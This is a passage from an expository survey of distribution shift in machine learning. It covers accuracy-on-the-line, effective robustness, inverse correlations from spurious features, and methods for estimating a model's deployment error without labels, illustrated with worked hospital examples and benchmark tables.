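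This calculation explains why the probit is a natural scale, but real data are more complicated. It implies that a model with 50% source accuracy also gets 50% on the target, whereas the ImageNet line above turns 50% into 38%. (ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the two-class calculation doesn't strictly apply.)

The calculation also assumes that the shift is unrelated to the classifiers, so the points may not fall on a line when this assumption fails. ImageNet-A violates it because its makers kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rise steeply for stronger models, so the points form a bent curve.

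The calculation also assumes that the inputs' pattern of variation changes only in overall size. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images.

### Camelyon17

Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, is a clear exception to the line. A model has to decide whether a small patch of breast cancer tissue contains tumour. The target patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% source accuracy, Miller and colleagues found target accuracies from about 50%, which is chance level, to about 95%. The error gap therefore ranged from about zero to 45 points.

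Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the scatter. Strong data augmentation (altering the training pictures) reduced it considerably but didn't eliminate it. Clustering is another possible cause, because patches from the same slide or hospital resemble each other and the target data come from a single hospital. In a simulation, using near-copies of CIFAR-10 pictures to make the test set less varied increased the scatter.

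### Effective robustness

If the points do lie on a line, the size of the gap depends on how accurate a model is. Applying the ImageNet line above to other source accuracies gives:

| Source accuracy | Target accuracy on the line | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3% | 3.7 |
| 30% | 21.0% | 9.0 |
| 60% | 47.4% | 12.6 |
| 80% | 69.0% | 11.0 |
| 95% | 89.7% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 97.2% | 1.8 |

Very bad and very good models both have small gaps, because the bad ones have little accuracy to lose and the good ones classify most images with a large margin. A developer who raises a model's source accuracy from 80% to 95% halves the gap without doing anything specific about distribution shift.

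Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model with the line. If β(x) is the target accuracy that ordinary models with source accuracy x reach, a model's effective robustness is

ρ(f) = target accuracy of f − β(source accuracy of f)

They fit β only on ordinary models, using the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the axes much as the probit does. In their hypothetical example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The ImageNet line above predicts 69% for the first and 82% for the second, so their effective robustness is +6 and −6 points. A third model that falls from 95% to 89.7% has nearly the same gap as the first (5.3 points against 5), but its effective robustness is zero.

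A model with high effective robustness isn't necessarily worth using, because a change in training can lower source accuracy so much that even mediocre target accuracy is higher than predicted. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the target accuracy with the change minus the target accuracy without it. They found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny malicious changes to pixels, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with slightly different frames of the same video. But the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so although they were above the line, on average they got more frames wrong than an ordinary ResNet-50.

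On newly collected pictures, most of the more accurate models that scored clearly above the line had trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set contains. The gains were small, such as 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.1 points for one trained on 300 million Google images. Another network trained on the same Google images was 0.2 points below the line, so more data didn't always help.

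The second hospital, whose classifier falls from 92% accuracy to 82.5%, could make the same comparison. If other vendors' classifiers with 92% source accuracy also reach about 82% there, changing vendor won't help much, and the hospital should look at its equipment or its mix of patients. If the others reach 88%, its classifier has an effective robustness of −5.5 points, and the hospital should probably buy another.

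### Models with different training data

The comparison assumes that all the models have the same source distribution. Many current models are trained on large web datasets, so the usual source test set may resemble the training data of some models but not others. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can reverse the comparison's conclusion.

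One study compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, using ImageNet-V2 as the target for both. When the source test was ImageNet, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line and seemed more robust. When the source test was made from YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models seemed more robust.

A model does worse on a source test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a low target accuracy that is easy to beat. If the hospital tests one vendor's classifier and a competitor's on the first vendor's own X-rays, the competitor's will probably have lower source accuracy, a smaller gap and higher effective robustness, but it may be no better at the hospital.

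Shi and colleagues' solution is to test every model on two source tests, one for each kind of training data, and to fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(target accuracy) = w₁ logit(accuracy on test 1) + w₂ logit(accuracy on test 2) + b

They also tried this with 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture of the two. On CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet models' average effective robustness fell from 3.9 points to 0.6, and the average prediction error fell from 2.2 points to just under 1. A plane always fits the models used to build it at least as well as a line, so some of this improvement is automatic.

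Researchers who used only ImageNet as the source test had reported unusually high effective robustness for CLIP, a kind of model trained on images and their captions. Those gains shrank when Shi and colleagues added a second source test. The method requires knowing each model's training data and having a matching test set, which is difficult for commercial models whose developers keep that data secret.

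Pretraining can change the relationship between source and deployment error even when the final stage of training uses the same data. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or FMoW stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they formed a different line. They suggest, but did not test, that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which would help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellites that always look straight down.

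They also applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training them on CIFAR-10. These models had a smaller gap than the usual line predicts, but they still did worse on the rebuilt pictures than on the old ones. Part of the usual gap therefore seems to come from models learning the source's peculiarities, and part from the target's pictures being harder.

### Inverse correlations

A model can learn to rely on a clue that works in the source but fails in the target. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained to recognise a collapsed lung in medical images. Many of the sick patients in the data already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model learned to look for the tube, which patients who still need a diagnosis don't have yet.

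Suppose the appearance of the lung gives the right answer for 80% of patients in both source and target, while the tube gives it for 95% in the source and 40% in the target. A model that uses only the lung gets 80% on both. One that uses the tube for a random half of the patients and the lung for the rest gets 87.5% on the source and 60% on the target. One that always uses the tube gets 95% and 40%. Across these three models, target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises, so choosing by source accuracy would select the worst one for deployment.

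In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained each network's last layer with ten random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the retrained models with slightly higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The number of passes accounted for most of the pattern.

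The differences in source accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained 24,000 models with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. Across these models, target accuracy first rose with source accuracy and then fell. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations between the two, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

The choice of models helps explain why earlier researchers missed this pattern. Wenzel and colleagues had reported no trade-off between source accuracy and robustness in a large study of models pretrained on ImageNet. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one graph, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical band like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found. Another team had also reported no correlation, but it had tuned every model for the highest source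 accuracy and got 98% to 99% each time, which left so little variation that a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

These results undermine the common practice of keeping the version of a model with the best source accuracy. On two of the datasets, this choice clearly sacrificed target accuracy. Teney and colleagues don't know how common such cases are, and many of their clearest examples on Camelyon17 come from models they deliberately trained to be unusual. The trade-off also isn't inherent to the task, since the best methods for Camelyon17 use extra knowledge about the task and beat all of Teney and colleagues' models on both source and target accuracy.

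### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a way to make the slope negative. They used FMoW images in which the type of object was linked to the region of the world, gave each training label a 50% chance of corruption, and trained more than 400 networks. Among the networks that memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when they stopped training before the networks had memorised the noisy labels.

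To memorise a wrong answer for one training image, a network has to use something that distinguishes that image from the others, often a feature irrelevant to the task. Each memorised mistake can make the network rely partly on such features. This does little harm while the features are distributed as they were in training, but a distribution shift can change many of them at once.

For example, suppose a diagnostic model adds up evidence into a score and classifies a patient as sick if the score is positive. No sick patient has scored above 1, and the model puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 20 irrelevant features. If the shift moves each of these features by an average of one unit in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 2 on average, and the model now classifies the typical sick patient as healthy. If these movements also vary from patient to patient with a standard deviation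 of 1, the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues guarantees an error rate of at least 92% among the sick patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly. With 12 irrelevant features, the guaranteed minimum is only 15%.

More data can make this worse. If 5% of labels are wrong, 100,000 examples contain 5,000 wrong labels and a million contain 50,000. In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets raised source accuracy with or without wrong labels, but lowered target accuracy when some labels were wrong.

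A 50% chance of corruption is much higher than most developers would accept, and the effect on handwritten digits appeared only at the higher noise levels. The theorem also applies only when the shift opposes the model's weights. These experiments therefore show that wrong labels can reverse the line, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Whether a benchmark with a line tests the right thing

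Some researchers have taken the line as evidence that misleading clues are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that it shows a fault in the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on misleading clues, and prove that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined, from WILDS and a similar collection called DomainBed, had a line. On their account, a model could score well on these datasets while relying on misleading clues such as chest tubes.

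*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with deliberately misleading backgrounds, similarly points out that FMoW's target images are several years newer than its training images but don't reverse the misleading correlations in the training data.

A line can also hide harm that all the models share. Suppose every model relies on the chest tube for half of its patients, and the models differ only in how well they read the lung, from 60% to 90% correct. Their source accuracies run from 77.5% to 92.5%, and their target accuracies from 50% to 65%. The points form a perfect line (on the untransformed scale), yet every model loses 27.5 percentage points because of the tube. The correlation reflects only how the models differ, so detecting the shared loss also requires checking how far the points fall below the line where source and target accuracy are equal.

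Salaudeen and colleagues recommend prioritizing benchmarks without a line and looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. But a benchmark without a line isn't necessarily a good one. Pixel noise on CIFAR-10 also weakens the line, and a small or repetitive test set can scatter the points. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that even among benchmarks designed to contain misleading clues, the best methods on one do badly on another. They advise developers to choose the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

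### What averaging hides

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present OODSelect, a method that searches a target set for a subset of a given size on which source accuracy and target accuracy have the lowest possible correlation. They used some models to choose the examples and different ones to measure the correlation.

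One study trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an X-ray showed any disease, and used a fifth collection as the target. Across the models, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 target X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). Other datasets also had large subsets with a negative correlation, including almost half of a set of online comments, but in PACS the largest such subset had only about 6% of the images.

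Three quarters of the pictures can go against the overall trend. For example, a weaker model might get 75% right on the 77% and 50% right on the other 23%, while a stronger model gets 72% and 80%. The stronger model is then more accurate overall, at 73.8% against 69.3%, even though it does worse for most patients.

The search looks for the worst subset, so some effect is to be expected. However, the correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero on the pictures that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The result also held, though less strongly, when the two groups of models had different architectures. But the measurement used new models on the same pictures, so it provides little evidence about new patients.

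A doctor would also find it hard to recognise the affected patients in advance. One group of conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, was somewhat more common in the subset (68%) than overall (61%). The published abstract says the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of averaging, which fits the evidence better than "often", the word used in the preprint's abstract.

### The case for the line

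Miller and colleagues themselves reported Camelyon17 and the noisy pictures as exceptions to the line, which they never claimed was universal. They also left open whether raising source accuracy is the best way to raise target accuracy. Some of the criticism is really aimed at broader advice, such as Wenzel and colleagues' recommendation that people who want robust models focus on source error.

Salaudeen and colleagues also discuss a more fundamental reply, that a correlation isn't spurious if it still helps on the target as a whole. In the example with two models, a hospital that wants the fewest wrong diagnoses should choose the stronger one, even though it does worse for 77% of patients. This argument is good if all mistakes are equally bad, but much weaker if the mistakes fall on patients who need urgent treatment, or if the next hospital has more patients of the kind the stronger model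 gets wrong.

Developers seldom train thousands of deliberately different models, and among the models they normally build, those with higher source accuracy have also had higher target accuracy on many image datasets. If a hospital has no target labels and must choose between a classifier with 80% source accuracy and one with 95%, the second is usually the better choice. If both have 95%, as in Camelyon17, source accuracy gives the hospital no reason to prefer either.

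### From many models to one

A line predicts a model's gap only for the target dataset it was fitted to. The ImageNet line above predicts that a model with 85% source accuracy will reach about 75% on ImageNet-V2, a gap of 10 points, but it can't be used to predict accuracy on photos from a wildlife camera. Fitting a new line for those photos requires testing several models on labeled examples, and the same labels could be used to measure the model's gap directly.

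Without labels from the new hospital, one can't plot target accuracy, so one can't tell whether the models would fall almost exactly on a line, as they did on FMoW, or not, as on Camelyon17. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes checking this with unlabelled data, by testing whether the rate at which pairs of models agree also follows a line.

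## Tests of methods that estimate deployment error without labels

Swapping the cat and dog labels, as in the earlier example, raises a classifier's error from 5% to 95% without changing the pictures. An estimate based only on the unlabelled pictures must therefore be the same before and after the swap. The safest estimate is 50%, which is off by 45 points in both cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. One can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine P_T(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input in the target. Suppose someone could find every classifier's accuracy without labels. They could then compare two classifiers that differ only on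 one kind of X-ray, which one always labels "sick" and the other "healthy". From the difference in accuracy, they could work out how many of those patients are sick. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible classifier.

The estimated error can change a lot depending on which of the two best-known kinds of shift, label shift or covariate shift, is assumed. The pneumonia detector from earlier flags 6.4% of X-rays in summer, and about 30% of the patients it flags are healthy. Suppose a hospital records only whether the detector flags a patient, and the flagged share rises to 28.4% in winter. If this is label shift, more patients have pneumonia and the error is 4.4%. If it is covariate shift, there are more X-rays of the kind the detector flags, about 30% of them still come from healthy patients, and the error is 8.8%. Garg and colleagues proved that,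 for a pair of overlapping bell curves, any method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other.

Allowing for both kinds of shift at once doesn't solve the problem. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, studies label shifts followed by covariate shifts and notes that the target inputs alone don't determine such a combined shift uniquely. If the two can combine in any proportion, the detector could flag 28.4% of inputs and have any error from about 4% to almost 72%.

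### Importance weighting

The oldest approach assumes covariate shift and gives each labelled source case a weight w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x), so that common target inputs count for more:

R_T(f) = E_S[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)]

In the hospital example, group B grows from 20% to 50% of patients, so each source patient in group B gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and each patient in group A gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The estimated error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%, but the true error is 17.5%. The estimate is five points too low because it misses the higher error within group B. Weights that also take age into account could recover the difference if it arises because the patients are older, but no weights based on the inputs can recover it if it arises from a different diagnostic rule.

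With more than a few groups, the weights are unknown, so practitioners estimate them by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a patient an 80% chance of coming from the second hospital, the patient's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

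n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With the weights above, 10,000 source patients are worth about 6,400 unweighted ones. If group B had made up only 1% of the source, its 100 patients would each have a weight of 50, and the 10,000 would be worth about 400. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that the average squared weight controls both the variance of the weighted error and the effective sample size. If the source contained no patients from group B, the method would fail because there would be nobody from that group to reweight.

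### Estimation under label shift

If only the frequency of the labels has changed, the detector's error rate within each class stays the same, and one needs to find the new frequency. The detector flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 2% of the others, so if a share π of the patients have pneumonia, the flagged share is

q = 0.9π + 0.02(1 − π)

With q = 28.4%, this gives π = (0.284 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 30%, and so the correct error of 4.4%. With more classes, the calculation becomes a system of linear equations based on the confusion matrix, the table of how often the model gives each answer for each true label. The method needs a reasonably good classifier. If a detector flags 30% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, the formula divides by 0.1, so any sampling error in q grows tenfold.

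A popular alternative uses the label frequencies in the source data as its first estimate of those in deployment. It adjusts every predicted probability to the current estimate, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) report in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that earlier research found this method more accurate than using the confusion matrix, provided the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Their own method needs a weaker form of calibration. It starts from the cases on which the model is most confident and updates the estimated frequencies one case at a time. It did better than the repeated averaging on two sets of small images.

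All three methods assume that P(X|Y) is fixed. Suppose the share of patients with pneumonia stays at 5%, but a new scanner makes the detector flag 10% of healthy patients instead of 2%. The detector now flags 14% of all patients. The confusion-matrix calculation attributes the extra flags to more pneumonia, so it estimates that 13.6% of patients have pneumonia and that the error is 3.1%, while the true error is 10%.

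### Differences of confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest is the model's confidence. If a model were perfectly calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy. But neural networks are often overconfident, and usually more so after a shift.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues) therefore estimates accuracy from the change in average confidence. Suppose the hospital classifier has an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 92% at the first hospital, and an average confidence of 88% at the second. Confidence fell by 7 points, so the method subtracts 7 points from the original accuracy, which gives an estimated accuracy of 85% and an estimated error of 15%. This is closer to the true error of 17.5% than the 12% estimated from average confidence alone.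 The method assumes that the model is equally overconfident at both hospitals. Here its overconfidence grew from 3 points to 5.5, so the estimated error is 2.5 points too low.

Guillory and colleagues also tried fitting a regression that turns the fall in confidence into a fall in accuracy. They fitted it on artificially damaged ImageNet pictures, whose labels they had, and applied it to natural shifts such as ImageNet-V2 and sketches of the same objects. Over 12 networks and six natural shifts, the average misses were:

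| Estimate of target accuracy | Average miss, in points |
|---|---|
| Same as source accuracy | 23 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 |
| Source accuracy minus the fall in confidence | 7.2 |
| Fall in confidence, with regression | 5.0 |

Distances between the two sets of inputs did worse. The Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of a network's internal features, was as good as the fall in confidence at predicting accuracy on new kinds of artificial damage, but on natural shifts it did worse than plain average confidence. A relation between distance and accuracy fitted on fog and blur apparently doesn't carry over to sketches.

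The fall in confidence also predicts accuracy poorly on ImageNet-A, a set of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The predictions were off by an average of 38.9 points, or 29.3 when the researchers fitted the regression on natural shifts instead. Selecting images that a model gets wrong lowers its accuracy much more than its confidence.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a method that needs no regression. They choose a confidence threshold t so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error, and then estimate the target error as the share of target cases below it:

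P_S(confidence < t) = R_S(f)

estimated R_T(f) = P_T(confidence < t)

The hospital classifier has 8% source error. Suppose 8% of the source patients have a confidence below 0.7, so t = 0.7. If 16% of the patients at the second hospital are below 0.7, the estimated error is 16%. The patients below the threshold needn't be the ones the classifier gets wrong. Only the two shares have to match, and the method assumes that they still match after the shift. (Garg and colleagues also tried replacing confidence with entropy, which takes all of the probabilities into account.)

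This can detect changes that weighting by group misses. Suppose 5% of group A and 20% of group B have confidence scores below the threshold at the first hospital, matching the error rate in each group. If patients in group B are harder to diagnose at the second hospital and the classifier is less sure about them, 30% of them may fall below the threshold. The estimate is then 17.5%, which is correct. But if only the doctors' diagnostic rule has changed, the confidence scores stay the same and the estimate is 12.5%, as with importance weighting.

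In experiments by Garg and colleagues, thresholded confidence estimated deployment error two to four times as accurately as earlier methods across image and language datasets. They acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts, because their impossibility result applies to it.

### Agreement between models

An alternative to using one model's confidence is to train several models on the same data and count how often they disagree on target inputs. Suppose 90% of training runs would produce a model that classifies a certain kind of X-ray as pneumonia, and 90% of patients with such X-rays do have it. A randomly chosen model is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and two randomly chosen models disagree with the same probability. In this case, the disagreement rate, which can be measured without labels, equals the average error.

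The equality fails if the models tend to make the same mistakes. If only half of those patients have pneumonia, the average error is 50%, but the models still disagree only 18% of the time. Models that all rely on the same chest tube would agree closely even when they were wrong.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* uses agreement less directly. If the agreement rates of pairs of models follow a line, its slope and intercept stand in for those of the accuracy line. (Rosenfeld and Garg's critic also relies on disagreement, but it gives an upper limit on the error instead of an estimate.)

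Agreement can be useful even when the models are badly calibrated. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of label-free methods, checked calibration on artistic pictures of ImageNet objects and on microscope images of cells. Calibration was poor on both and worse on the cells, yet agreement ranked the models by accuracy almost perfectly there, for reasons that are unclear.

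### Calibrated estimators for tabular data

Banks and insurers mostly use models that work on tables of customer data. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, combine weighting with calibration for such models. Their method, PAPE, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and use it to give each source case an importance weight.
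2. Using the weighted source cases, learn how often each of the model's scores goes with a positive label.
3. Compute from these corrected probabilities how often the model is likely to be wrong on the target.

For example, suppose the model gives a customer a 90% chance of repaying a loan, and 80% of the reweighted source customers with that score repaid. The model predicts repayment, so this customer adds 0.2 to the expected number of mistakes.

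Białek and colleagues, most of whom work at NannyML, a company that sells monitoring software, tested this on US census data. They trained models on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data and estimated performance on blocks of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018, in 959 combinations of dataset and model. They measured misses in standard errors, the amount by which a score typically varies by chance between blocks of this size:

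| Method | Average miss, accuracy | Average miss, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.68 | 2.54 |
| Thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 3.02 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.18 | 2.58 |
| Calibration without weights | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Importance weighting | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| PAPE | 0.99 | 0.91 |

PAPE's accuracy estimates left little room for improvement, since chance alone would cause an average miss of about 0.8 standard errors. At 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, and assuming no change would have missed by only 1.5 points. The shifts were therefore mild, and the results are little evidence of how the methods would perform on a very different population. The F1 score combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Thresholded confidence estimates F1 badly, which is unsurprising because the method estimates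 the share of wrong answers.

PAPE doesn't work under concept shift or for target inputs that have no counterpart in the source. These limits, from the paper's limitations section, contradict the abstract's claim that PAPE needs no assumptions about the nature of the shift. In one test with blocks of different sizes, all the methods were less accurate on small blocks, and importance weighting lost the most accuracy.

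In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate each class separately. They argue that neural networks are often more overconfident when some classes are rare in the training data, so a single correction for all classes can distort the estimate. This matters in medicine, where the disease is often the rare class.

### Shifts in a few features

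Covariate shift and label shift each assume that one relation between the inputs and the label stays fixed. In 2022, Chen and colleagues defined sparse joint shift, which lets the label and a few inputs change together, provided the distribution of the other inputs stays the same given the label and those few inputs. For example, the second hospital may have more elderly patients and a different rate of disease at each age, as long as patients of the same age and diagnosis have similar test results at both hospitals. Their method, SEES, looks for a way to weight source examples by the label and the changed inputs so that the source inputs resemble the target inputs. A new scanner that alters many measurements at once would violate the assumption.

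Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid estimating the full ratio between the distributions. They pick some statistics of the inputs, Φ(x), and look for the smallest reweighting of the source, in terms of Kullback-Leibler divergence, that makes the averages of those statistics match the target. The weights have a simple form:

λᵢ ∝ exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ))

with one number in ξ for each statistic. In the hospital example, let Φ be 1 for patients in group B and 0 for the others. Then ξ = log 4 ≈ 1.39, each patient in group B counts four times as much as one in group A, and the estimated error is again 12.5%.

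Keeping the weights as even as possible reduces the variance problem, but the choice of statistics to match still matters. Amoukou and colleagues give an example in which half of the reweighted source readings are −1 and half are +1, while half of the target readings are −2 and half are +2. The average is zero in both, so matching it achieves nothing. They prove that if the statistics can express every possible disagreement between two models in a class, the estimate is off by at most λ, the combined error of the best joint model. For decision trees this would take an impractical number of statistics, so they divide each input and the model's own prediction into ten bins and match the share of cases in each bin. They acknowledge that no reweighting method can be accurate if λ is large.

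They tested the method on tabular data, including census data from different states and years. They defined error as the average distance between the predicted probability and the true label. The table gives average misses, in points, for shifts that raised this error considerably:

| Method | Few inputs shift, error up 11–21 points | Inputs and labels shift, error up 27–34 points | Census shifts, error up 24–34 points |
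|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic Projection Alignment | 0.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| SEES, continuous version | 1.7 | 22.2 | 18.6 |
| SEES, binned version | 4.4 | 23.5 | 16.3 |
| Importance weights from a classifier | 2.6 | 24.9 | 16.7 |

In the middle column, Entropic Projection Alignment does better than SEES, even though SEES was built for this kind of shift. One likely reason is that Entropic Projection Alignment matches the spread of the model's predictions, which changes when the label frequencies change. But its weights depend only on the inputs, so it can't detect a change in the doctors' diagnostic rule any better than ordinary importance weighting can.

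A hospital may only want to know whether the error has risen. When only a few inputs shifted, the new method detected 77% of the harmful shifts and gave a false alarm on 6% of the harmless ones. The binned version of SEES detected slightly more (79%) but gave three times as many false alarms.

### ODP-Bench

Papers that propose a method usually test it on datasets of their own choosing. Yu and colleagues therefore ran ten existing methods on the same 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. For each dataset they ranked the models by true accuracy and by the score that a method gives them, and computed Spearman's rank correlation:

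ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if ρ is above 0.7. Here are some of the results:

| Target dataset | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
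|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (damaged pictures) | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.996 | 5 |
| FMoW | 0.964 | 0.172 | 0.859 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.637 | 2 |
| CelebA (hair colour in portraits) | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.162 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 | 1 |

The methods do best on artificial damage, which is also what earlier papers tested most often. Those papers also tended to compare only models with the same architecture, where correlations above 0.95 were common. ODP-Bench mixes architectures, which is harder and closer to the choice that a buyer faces. (The 0.7 cutoff is arbitrary, and thresholded confidence nearly reached it on iWildCam.)

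On CheXpert, where the target consists only of sick women, most of the methods rank the models almost at random or backwards. A hospital that chose the model with the smallest fall in confidence would therefore probably get one of the worst. CelebA's target consists of blond men, who are rare in its training data. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence causes the poor rankings. Models trained on CelebA learn that blond hair goes with women, so they tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues split the pictures in PACS by the type of object shown, which also produces narrow subgroups but without a strong misleading correlation. The average rank correlation over five methods stayed between 0.64 and 0.79.

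That supports their explanation, although PACS also differs from the medical and portrait datasets in other ways. When every patient in the target is sick, the label frequencies have also changed as much as possible. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that two of the methods, both based on optimal transport, assume a small change in label frequencies. This may be why those two methods did so badly on such targets. One of them scored −0.960 on Waterbirds, where the target is water birds pictured on land, while the difference of confidences scored 0.825.

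No method was reliable on every dataset. The only one that passed on CheXpert, with a score of 0.782, measures how far apart the classes are in a network's internal features, but it scored −0.850 on a set of online comments. A developer would have to know what kind of shift to expect before choosing a method, and that is usually what the developer is trying to find out.

One method, Meta-Distribution Energy, makes the benchmark's averages look worse than they should. Its score is negative on 23 of the 29 datasets. On CIFAR-10-C it is −0.832, which lowers the average of all ten methods to 0.746, while the other nine average 0.921. A strongly negative score can be as informative as a positive one if its sign stays the same on new data, because a user could then reverse the ranking. This method's sign is not consistent, since its score is positive on CheXpert and five other datasets.

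### Good rankings and bad estimates

Suppose three classifiers have target accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and a method estimates 90%, 92% and 94%. The rank correlation is 1, but the estimates are 14 to 30 points too high. The ranking is enough for a hospital that must buy one of the three, but a hospital that accepts no more than 10% error would deploy the best one expecting 6% error and get 20%. Yu and colleagues chose rank correlation because many of the methods produce a score that isn't an estimate of accuracy.

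Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) report in *ALSA* how far the estimates were from the true accuracy. Their method uses logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. It places a set of reference points, called anchors, among the logits of labelled source cases and learns how likely answers near each anchor are to be right. It then estimates accuracy by averaging these probabilities over the target cases. The method assumes that an answer with given logits is as likely to be right in the target as in the source, so it too will overestimate accuracy if the model becomes confidently wrong.

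The table shows average misses in percentage points:

| Target | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.63 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 3.22 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.82 | 4.69 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-100-C (damaged pictures) | 9.46 | 7.80 | 3.85 | 6.56 |
| MNIST-M (altered digits) | 13.27 | 13.44 | 13.63 | 3.09 |
| Office-31 (office objects from different image sources) | 38.67 | 34.47 | 41.55 | 7.77 |
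| ogbn-arxiv (later scientific papers) | 9.06 | 3.67 | 25.31 | 1.30 |

Thresholded confidence is the most accurate of these methods on ImageNet-V2 and the least accurate on Office-31, where it is off by 42 points. ALSA is never off by more than 10 points on average, but its developers ran these tests, and two of the simpler methods beat it on ImageNet-V2.

On the scientific papers, thresholded confidence ranked the years well for one network, SAGE, but estimated its accuracy badly. The estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with true accuracy across the years, but they were off by 25 points on average. The R² around the line where estimated and true accuracy are equal was −48, so the squared errors were about 49 times as large as those from always guessing the average true accuracy. Average confidence was off by only 1.3 points for the same network.

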